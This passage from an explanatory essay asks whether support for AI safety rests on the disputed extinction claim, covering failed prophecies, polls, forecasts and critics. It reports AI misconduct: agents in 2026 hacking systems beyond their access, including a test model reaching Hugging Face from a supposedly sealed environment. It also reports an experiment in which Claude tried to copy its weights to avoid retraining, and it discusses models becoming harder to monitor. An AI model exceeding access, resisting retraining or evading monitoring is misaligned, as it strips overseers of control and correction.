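Most other groups also did badly after a failed prophecy. Researchers followed a Pentecostal group in the early 1960s and a Baha'i group in the early 1980s, and did not find the surge of conviction and recruiting that Festinger's book describes. Jehovah's Witnesses survived several failed prophecies but recruited less after them. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that scholars had overestimated how often groups survive, because groups that ended are harder to find. Kelly also argues that even in the published cases, the most common outcome was that the group ended.

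Groups that drew their prophecies from the Bible survived more often than those that relied on a leader's personal revelations. This may be because believers can reject one interpretation of the Bible and still trust the Bible, whereas a prophet's mistake casts doubt on everything else the prophet has said. The ozone campaign had a similar advantage in 1992, since the failed Arctic forecast did not affect the measurements from Antarctica. Small religious groups are an imperfect model for risk movements, though, because their members sometimes gave up jobs to wait for a predicted day, and most campaigners have not done this.

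### What remains of cognitive dissonance

The theory no longer depends on the study of Martin's followers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a 2024 test with nearly 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories. Most of the laboratories had some students write in favour of higher tuition fees, which students usually oppose, while a control group wrote about something neutral. Students who argued for higher fees became more favourable to them, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change more, but students who had a choice changed no more than those who had none.

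The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who work on the theory, defend it in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026). They point out that even the students without a choice felt fairly free, and that students who felt freer changed their attitudes more. The second point is weak, because students who already half-liked the idea may have felt freer when they wrote in its favour. The Harmon-Joneses also cite a 1975 experiment in which Christians read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God. Those who thought the article was genuine later expressed stronger faith in his divinity.

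People seem to adjust their attitudes to match what they have said and done, which is a reason to expect active members to leave more slowly than casual supporters. There is much less evidence that a failed prediction makes a whole movement recruit harder.

### Claims that seem to fit the evidence

The sociologists Robert Benford and David Snow use the word "frame" for a movement's account of what is wrong, who is to blame and what to do about it. In a 2000 review, they argued that a frame persuades people partly through its empirical credibility, meaning that its claims appear to fit events in the world. Even false claims can have this credibility, as long as the people the movement hopes to win over find them believable.

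A movement can keep its support after a scientific correction, partly because supporters may have other reasons to believe its warnings. The BSE epidemic made warnings about GM food more believable to British shoppers, even though it had nothing to do with genetic engineering, because they had just seen official assurances about beef fail. Rat studies could not change that memory. Similarly, one wrong number, such as the water figure in a book on AI that its author later corrected, need not harm a campaign whose supporters can point to other evidence.

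The idea is easier to apply in hindsight, since any frame that succeeded must have seemed credible to someone. To test it, researchers would have to rate how well a movement's claims seemed to fit events before knowing whether its support would grow or shrink.

### When interest fades without a correction

A movement can also lose support even if its claim is never corrected. In a 1972 essay on environmental politics, the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle with five stages. At first, only experts and interest groups notice a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. They gradually realize how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Many become discouraged or bored, and some avoid the subject because thinking about it frightens them. Finally, another issue takes its place,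 although the original problem may not have improved.

Downs thought a problem is most likely to go through this cycle when it harms only a minority, when the arrangements that cause it benefit many people or a powerful few, and when news about it is no longer exciting. Nuclear winter fits only partly, because the end of the Cold War gave people a stronger reason to stop worrying than boredom did.

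Public interest in an issue tends to fade anyway, as Downs's issue-attention cycle describes, so the effect of a correction is hard to measure. If support falls by a fifth in the two years after a claim fails, some of that loss might have happened without the correction, and only a comparison with a similar movement whose claims held up would show how much. Downs also noted that agencies and programmes created while interest is high usually outlast it. Governments still pay into the ozone treaty's fund, for example, long after most voters stopped thinking about the ozone layer.

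### Officials and experts

Officials and experts could react to a correction more or less strongly than the public. An expert who keeps defending a refuted claim loses standing with colleagues who know the evidence. An official who has already backed a law may prefer to find new reasons for it, because withdrawing support would mean admitting a mistake.

In 2019, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues reported experiments with 954 Danish politicians. The politicians tended to misread evidence that conflicted with their existing attitudes, and giving them more evidence made this worse. But the experiments did not test whether politicians abandon a movement after learning that it misled them. The fact-check and gun-control experiments cannot answer that question either, because they measured the opinions of ordinary citizens.

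A direct study would start with officials who cited a claim when they backed a measure, and record whether they changed their position after scientists corrected the claim. It would also have to follow similar officials who gave other reasons, because elections and lobbying change policy too. Reagan's election, for example, probably changed policy while estimates of ozone loss were falling.

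## Which disputed claims does support for AI safety rest on?

The claim that AI could cause human extinction is still disputed as of December 2026. Some of the people who build the most capable AI systems believe it, while other experts call it a fantasy. Some researchers give it as their main reason for slowing AI down. But most of the public has other worries about AI too, and several of the claim's best-known critics still want strict regulation.

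### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had moved there earlier in the year from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, Coxon said he had found the company's safety work earnest. But he no longer thought any company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. He feared that AI systems would soon improve themselves and start refusing commands, and that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already."

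Coxon also wrote that AI developers believed their technology could kill everyone by 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people intend), replied that this was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), their colleague Samuel Marks wrote that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

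These statements are easy to confuse. Coxon described what colleagues thought possible by 2030, while Hubinger gave a personal probability for a period ending around 2036. Neither said that extinction was likely. Axios took the warnings seriously but called them "impossible to validate or appraise."

The warnings also predated Coxon's post. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case in a 2014 book, and suggests that the post was a final straw for people already uneasy about AI. Two days before the post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a coordinated slowdown. Coxon, Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had joined more than 1,000 researchers in asking governments to prepare a way to slow AI development if necessary.

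### Four steps to extinction

Like the forecast of a nuclear winter, the extinction claim is a chain. AI has to exceed human ability, acquire aims its makers did not intend and get past the safeguards, and the result has to be lethal to nearly everyone. The chance of the whole chain is:

P(extinction) = P(1) × P(2) × P(3) × P(4)

Each step's probability is the chance that it happens if the earlier steps have happened. If all four probabilities were equal, each would have to be about 56 percent to produce Hubinger's 10 percent, since 0.56⁴ ≈ 0.10. The three people in this table are invented to show how a disagreement about one step changes the total.

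| | Exceeds humans | Unintended aims | Safeguards fail | Lethal to nearly all | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about every step | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 11% |
| Doubts only the last step | 90% | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Fairly doubtful throughout | 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.4% |

Estimating a danger by multiplying the probabilities of its steps can mislead in the skeptic's favour. Anyone can make a danger look tiny by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability, especially if they treat connected steps as independent. For example, an AI that has already deceived its makers about its aims is more likely to get past their safeguards.

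#### AI exceeds human ability

The evidence for this step grew substantially in 2026. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch. The same month, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which mathematicians had tried to settle since 1991. Before those results, OpenAI had told reporters that its latest model amounted to artificial general intelligence.

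The computer scientist Cal Newport still argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or whether one is possible. He thinks enlarging today's language models will not be enough, and that people who say the models will design their own successors are avoiding the technical details. AI's work in mathematics makes the first point harder to defend, though mathematics may suit AI unusually well because a computer can check proofs.

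The evidence for Newport's doubts about self-improvement is better. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised. One achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and the other 2 percent. Newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether models can invent one.

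In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) denies that AI is superintelligent now but presumes that it eventually will be. About superintelligence, then, Marcus and many other skeptics disagree mostly over timelines.

#### It acquires aims its makers did not intend

The main evidence from 2026 is a series of incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) hacked systems they were not supposed to access. In the best-known case, a model that OpenAI was testing in an environment meant to be sealed found a route to the internet and got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The Wall Street Journal wrote that such hacks showed AI systems can adopt "nefarious goals" and try to hide them.

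Skeptics think people have read too much into the incidents. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, cited in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop the model from hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the route to the internet open. In her account, the operators could have switched the model off at any time had they been paying attention. Jerry Kaplan, interviewed in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), also sees limits to what the incidents showed.

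A model that breaks a rule during a test is quite different from one with a lasting aim of its own. People who accept the extinction claim reply that the difference matters less than it seems. They argue that a capable system could resist control without hating anyone, because almost any ambitious aim is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and impossible if the system is switched off. The incidents fit that argument, since they show a model getting around a barrier nobody wanted it to cross, but they don't show that it would do the same to avoid being shut down.

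#### Safeguards fail

Mitchell concludes from the Hugging Face incident that "OpenAI did not have proper security measures in place." This counts against the idea of an unstoppable machine, but it is not very reassuring, because Coxon's case depends on companies being careless. He thinks that firms racing one another and Chinese competitors will inevitably trade safety for speed. A safeguard has failed whether an engineer forgot to turn it on or a clever AI defeated it. The difference is that governments and companies know how to reduce carelessness, for example through inspections and liability.

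It is less clear that good safeguards would hold against a much more capable system. One current safeguard is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It also reported that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning. The companies hope that AI will help make later systems safe. Nobody has shown that this works for superintelligence, and nobody can test it fully until such a system exists.

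#### The result is lethal

The skeptics' case is strongest on the question of how AI would cause human extinction. Marcus writes that even a superintelligence with a motive would need some way to kill everyone, and that nobody who expects this has given a sophisticated explanation of how it would happen. The best attempt Marcus knows of is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but Marcus found its account of the extinction itself weak and unconvincing. Brian Martin raised the same objection to nuclear winter in the 1980s, asking how a failed harvest would kill everyone in Tasmania.

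Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody needs to know how AI would cause extinction. A beginner who plays chess against the best computer program can be sure of losing without predicting a single move. This is a good argument against demanding a detailed scenario. But the beginner starts with the same pieces as the computer, whereas people would start with control of the power stations, factories and armies. A chess program also has to trap only one king, while extinction would require the deaths of nearly all of more than eight billion people, some of them in very remote places.

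AI could cause human extinction without the war between humans and machines that Marcus assumes the claim implies. A system that ran the economy for its own purposes could destroy what people need to live without fighting them. Machines would have to control far more of the physical world than they do today, which makes extinction by 2030 harder to believe than extinction by 2100. Marks's phrase was "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)," and a permanent loss of human control would be one such outcome even if most people survived it. As with nuclear fall, a forecast of extinction could be wrong and the outcome could still be catastrophic.

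### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Other critics focus less on the four steps than on who benefits from describing them. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues that AI companies need enormous investment before they have a proven way to earn it back. To justify the money, he says, they have to seem to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and warnings that it could end civilization make it sound that powerful. He says the warnings serve this purpose whether or not the speaker intends it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $2 trillion when Coxon resigned.

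Richard Seymour makes a more hostile version of the argument in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026). Seymour thinks insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Marcus thinks a decade of such warnings has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more after each one.

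One reply is that warning of danger is a strange way to sell a product. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines a company advertising a microwave oven that cooks perfectly but paralyses its owners and has some chance of doing worse. The reply is fair when applied to customers, and Serazio himself describes AI as deeply unpopular. It is weaker against the claim about investors, who may pay for a powerful technology even if it frightens everyone else.

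The charge also fits some people badly. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. He told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable." Bostrom published his warning before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

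Serazio's argument does not require anyone to be lying, and Serazio says plainly that the risks can be real. Ball also thinks Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. The argument therefore concerns only the effect of the warnings and does not show whether they are true. It does give outsiders a reason not to treat the companies' fears as strong evidence. When Du Pont accepted in 1988 that its CFCs were destroying ozone, people could believe it partly because the admission was expensive. If a warning about AI helps a company raise money, the company's statement is weaker evidence, and outsiders have to look at the evidence for each step.

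Marcus's claim about investors could be tested by comparing when the companies received investment with when warnings appeared. The result would be hard to interpret because the companies also kept releasing better models, which would attract investment without any talk of doom.

#### Do the warnings distract from other harms?

Ball complains that nobody asked how Hubinger arrived at the figure, which "seems plucked out of thin air," and argues that being able to build AI does not make someone an expert on extinction. The point about expertise is strongest for the last step, which depends on biology, war and how societies hold together. The complaint about the number goes a little too far, since people routinely put probabilities on events that have never happened, as Ross Anderson did before the Y2K rollover. But Anderson gave separate figures for several outcomes and explained them, whereas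 critics can't check a single number given without reasoning.

Ball's larger worry is that talk of extinction hides fraud, deepfakes, child abuse images and copyright infringement. When journalists say that a model has "gone rogue," they also shift responsibility away from the company that ran it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of extinction distracts from the harms of data centers and AI weapons. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, considers the environmental damage done by AI companies the greater threat.

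Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about catastrophic risks from AI distract the public from its present harms. In their three surveys, reported in 2025 and covering 10,800 participants in all, some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks. The headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which stayed higher. The experiment did not test the effect of months of news coverage or measure what legislators spend their time on. Critics would still need evidence of their own to show that the public has been distracted.

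### What experts say when someone counts

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote in April that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. This was a journalist's summary, not a survey result. The largest survey is from 2023, when AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a narrower question of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests).

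| Who answered | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Will AI cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power? | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Will people's inability to control advanced AI cause this? | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 0.38% |

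The first two rows cannot both be right. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second answer should be no higher than the first, but it is twice as high. Different groups of researchers answered the two questions, and the wording seems to have affected their answers more than it should have. Only about 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and people who worry about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

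The surveys still show that most researchers see some danger, though they do not generally expect extinction. A typical researcher in 2023 could have agreed with the Inquirer that nothing showed imminent danger while giving a 5 percent chance of eventual disaster. Hubinger's estimate is well above the usual answers, especially given that it covers only ten years. All these surveys predate the advances of 2026, and the same researchers might answer differently now.

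Much of the disagreement is about timing. In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had eleven skeptics and eleven people worried about AI discuss its risks for weeks. The discussion brought them little closer. By the end, the skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about 0.1 percent, and the worried group's was 20 percent. But when the question covered the next thousand years and included terrible outcomes other than extinction, the skeptics' median was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent.

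Experts outside the companies still tend to expect a slower pace than insiders such as Coxon. In spring 2026 the same institute asked when AI would beat nearly all professionals at every mainly non-physical job, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Those answers came before the autumn's results in mathematics, and forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI. People have decades to work on the later steps if these forecasts are right, but only a year or two if Coxon is right.

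### What the public believes

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of US adults were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An AP-NORC poll published in October found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 percent thought too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one.

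The Quinnipiac question measured concern, not belief. Someone who thinks there is a 2 percent chance of extinction can sensibly be very concerned, and so can someone who has never thought about it and finds the question alarming. The poll came out the month Coxon resigned, so its figure may fall as the news fades. The AP-NORC question did not mention extinction, so the 64 percent includes people who want AI slowed for any reason.

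Polls that ask about one danger at a time cannot show which fear matters most, because large majorities express concern about nearly every danger. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71 percent of Americans feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77 percent feared that it would cause political chaos.

Open questions are better at showing why people worry about AI because respondents have to supply the reason themselves. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why. The most common answer, from 27 percent, was that AI would weaken people's skills and their connections with one another. A Gallup survey the same year found that 80 percent of respondents wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. So the public already favoured caution a year before Coxon's post, and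 fear of extinction was probably not the main reason.

### What would remain without the extinction claim

A researcher could test whether support for slowing AI depends on the extinction claim by giving half of a sample good evidence against the claim and then asking everyone whether they want AI slowed. The experiments on corrected claims suggest that many people would accept the evidence and keep their opinion. Critics of the extinction claim provide a rougher test because they already reject it. In October, Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that Marcus expects AI to cause deaths and considers the White House's reliance on self-regulation inadequate. Ball wants urgent legislation against fraud and deepfakes. Newport thinks that chasing superintelligence can do harm even if nobody builds it.

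Their support would not extend to every measure the AI safety movement wants. The Hugging Face incident is a reason for outside audits and better security, whatever people think about extinction. A law against deepfakes needs only evidence that deepfakes do harm. A permanent ban on superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, is much harder to justify without a serious danger of losing control of AI. People who fear mass unemployment might still back a ban, but they could also settle for taxes, retraining or a slower introduction of AI at work. Opponents of data centers have their own reasons for wanting less AI, and some of those rest on disputed claims too.

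Sanders gave *Newsnight* a different kind of reason, based on trust in experts. He said that anyone who did not listen when the experts themselves gave such warnings would have to be a "moron." That trust is reasonable for a senator who cannot assess alignment research himself. It also makes the support of such politicians depend partly on whether Coxon, Hubinger and Hinton turn out to be reliable, including on forecasts that can be checked long before anyone can settle the extinction claim.

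## Has the AI safety movement raised false alarms?

At a *New York Times* conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem." He said people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because AI "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world." The complaint would be fair if advocates had predicted that those systems would end the world. Critics often merge four kinds of statement, each of which can be wrong in a different way.

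| Kind of statement | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of capability | AI will do all of a company's research by 2027 | The date passes and AI cannot do it |
| Forecast of catastrophe | AI will kill everyone by 2030 | The date passes and people are alive |
| Precautionary proposal | Companies should stop training larger models for six months | The pause would cost more than the risk justified |
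| Statement about a particular model | This model is too easy to misuse to publish | The company publishes it and little misuse follows |

A proposal can be a bad idea, but it isn't a prediction that can turn out false. If a council bans building on low-lying streets, a year without floods doesn't prove it wrong, because it didn't predict a flood that year. Critics can still dispute the council's judgment that the danger justifies the ban.

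### GPT-2 and other particular models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and declined to publish the full version. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts, and spam as possible misuses, and did not mention extinction. It called the decision an experiment and added, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today." Critics remember OpenAI calling a feeble program too dangerous for the world, which is a much stronger claim than the announcement made.

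OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the first version was 8 percent of the full size. Larger versions followed in May and August 2019, while outside researchers studied how people could use them. In one test at Cornell University, 72 percent of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had helped choose the GPT-2 samples. Another group showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. In November, OpenAI released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far."

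This was a false alarm about GPT-2, though it was cautious and did little harm. It is hard to say whether the delay prevented anything. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had built equivalent models, but nobody had yet published a full-size one. The worry about the technology in general has proved more accurate, since later systems made fraud and fakery easy enough that Ball, a critic of the extinction claim, wants laws against them.

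Some supporters have been less careful than OpenAI was. In December 2024 researchers published an experiment in which they told Claude that its makers would retrain it to obey harmful requests. In some versions, Claude tried to copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model. A popular account on X posted that Anthropic had caught Claude trying to steal its weights, and that readers and everyone they loved "might be dead soon." The post left out that the researchers had set up the situation. One of the researchers tried to correct the impression that Claude had really tried to escape.

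### The 2023 letters

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The letter gave no date for a disaster, and its most alarming lines were questions, such as whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization." It also claimed that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks, which looks more accurate now than it did then.

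No company paused, and much stronger systems have appeared without a catastrophe, so the pause was not necessary for humanity to survive until late 2026. But the letter called on companies to spend the six months writing safety rules that outside experts would audit. After AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, it's hard to argue that such rules would have been useless.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published the extinction statement two months later. The one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign Pull the Plug, mocks technology leaders for having said that unimaginable risks were "imminent," and links those words to a news report about the statement. But the statement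 did not say when the danger would arrive.

### Thresholds that models soon passed

Critics have a better case against proposals to regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb is:

training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and word fragments it is trained on. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta published in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²), or about 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

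Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, collected several of these proposals in *2024*, a hostile review of the movement's year published in Techdirt. The table also includes one from the Future Society, a policy group.

| Who proposed it | Threshold in FLOP | What would happen above it |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 10²³ | A ban on publishing models openly |
| Future Society | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | Outside audits and strict security, and withdrawal of models not proved trustworthy |
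| Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture | 10²⁴ | No training at all |
| Future of Life Institute | 10²⁵ | Strict regulation |
| International Center for Future Generations | 10²⁵ | A ban on publishing models openly |

Weiss-Blatt writes that all these proposals claimed that models past the threshold "would bring DOOM," but this treats policy proposals as predictions. The Future of Life Institute said its threshold would cover fewer than ten existing systems, and strict regulation would be an odd response if it thought those systems were certain to destroy the world. Some people in the movement also say that critics have misdescribed certain proposals, which set liability rules rather than bans.

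A threshold of 10²³ FLOP was a mistake. Llama 2 was above it and already free to download, and nothing terrible followed. Even people who defend the movement against the charge of raising false alarms concede that some thresholds were unworkably low. A ban would have taken useful models away from researchers and small companies. The investor Rohit Krishnan complained that the danger line is always "just a bit higher than where we are today," and a movement that keeps raising the line does start to look as if it will always be warning of danger.

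### Did anyone predict a catastrophe that failed to happen?

In December 2024 one defender of the movement asked people on Twitter for a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had proved false. None of the replies contained one. The defender admitted that the search was weak, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of the defender's followers shared their views.

The closest example of a false alarm involved Stop AI, a protest group that blocks AI companies' offices. One reply said the group's website had once warned that every model above 10²³ FLOP risked a sudden takeoff and human extinction, and had demanded that companies delete all such models. The defender could not verify this but did not find it surprising, and called it the most straightforward example of crying wolf. If the account is right, Stop AI raised a false alarm about models that people were already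 using.

The lack of failed predictions is less impressive because many of the most frightening statements have no date. Stop AI's posters say that AI will kill us all, but not when. Eliezer Yudkowsky refuses to forecast a year. Others have given deadlines that have not arrived yet. Techdirt quotes Leahy as doubting in 2023 that humanity would "get out of this decade." Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said in 2025 that humanity had "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

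The defender also proposed a deadline, saying it will be fair to conclude that the movement cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most, by about 2035. This is a real concession, but the defender also argued in the same essay that nobody could accuse Geoffrey Hinton of crying wolf before 2043, because Hinton had said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would take 5 to 20 years. The deadline also concerns only what AI can do, so the movement would pass the test if a system capable of taking over appeared in 2034 and did no harm.

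*Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) suggests an earlier check. It asks people who worry about AI to reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025, with superhuman AI still seeming imminent. The post doesn't define "feels much as it did," so believers could easily decide that the condition hasn't been met.

### AI 2027 and its changing dates

The most famous dated forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 that describes how AI might become superhuman during 2027. In one of its two endings, companies slow down in time. In the other, AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. People can already check most of the scenario, because it forecasts AI capabilities, but it is too early to check the catastrophe.

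The title suggests more confidence than the forecasters had. They said in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians were later. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 45 percent spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total chance first passes 50 percent.

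Newspapers soon reported that the forecasters had backed away from their forecast. The Guardian's headline said that a leading expert had delayed the "possible destruction of humanity." The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the reports contained substantial errors. Some had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated the delay. The group admitted that it had not displayed the right numbers very prominently. It had also put 2027 in the scenario's title, so readers understandably remembered that year as the prediction.

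Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. On a test of fixing software bugs, they had expected a score of 85 percent by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. Self-grading deserves some suspicion, but anyone can check their grades because they published each prediction and result in a spreadsheet.

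Their forecast dates moved earlier again during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the timelines slightly.

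The largest change came on 10 November, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The speedup came five months earlier than in their original scenario, and their own model had put the chance of one that large at less than 4 percent.

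The 2025 stories about a delay look premature, but the new date is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and the forecasters warned that their hurried analysis might contain errors. People who move their forecast a year or more after one report are right to respond to evidence, but shifts that large show that no one should rely much on the exact year.

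### Most forecasters expected too little

Ball writes that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Some famous ones were, including Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, which led him to say that medical schools should stop training them. Hinton admits the error, and Bolt (2026) uses it against the current warnings in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*.

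The recent record is different. On 24 October 2026 Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were among those that were too low:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
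|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of human work | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

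The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted such progress in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy."

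Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk, and he chose which forecasts to feature. "Almost everyone" is also a slight overstatement. When Epoch AI checked a survey of forecasts for 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the actual result was 40.7 percent. The survey's forecasts were also close on most other tests, though they underestimated progress in hacking by 20 percentage points. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or the size of the economy so far. The warnings about mass unemployment that Jones lists among the failures have not come true yet.

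### Why this does not confirm the catastrophe

A forecaster who is right about mathematics tests has shown good judgment about AI's abilities, which is a reason to take that person's other forecasts more seriously. But the extinction claim also needs AI to acquire unintended aims, defeat safeguards and kill nearly everyone. Take the person from the earlier calculation who was fairly doubtful throughout, giving the first step 50 percent and each of the others 20. If superhuman AI becomes certain and nothing else changes, the chance of extinction rises from:

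0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4 percent

to:

1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent

That is twice the risk, but still under 1 percent. The other steps might change as well, since faster progress leaves less time to build safeguards, but that argument needs separate support. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) similarly distinguishes forecasting dangerous abilities by 2030 from forecasting that AI will defeat every safeguard and eliminate humanity by then.

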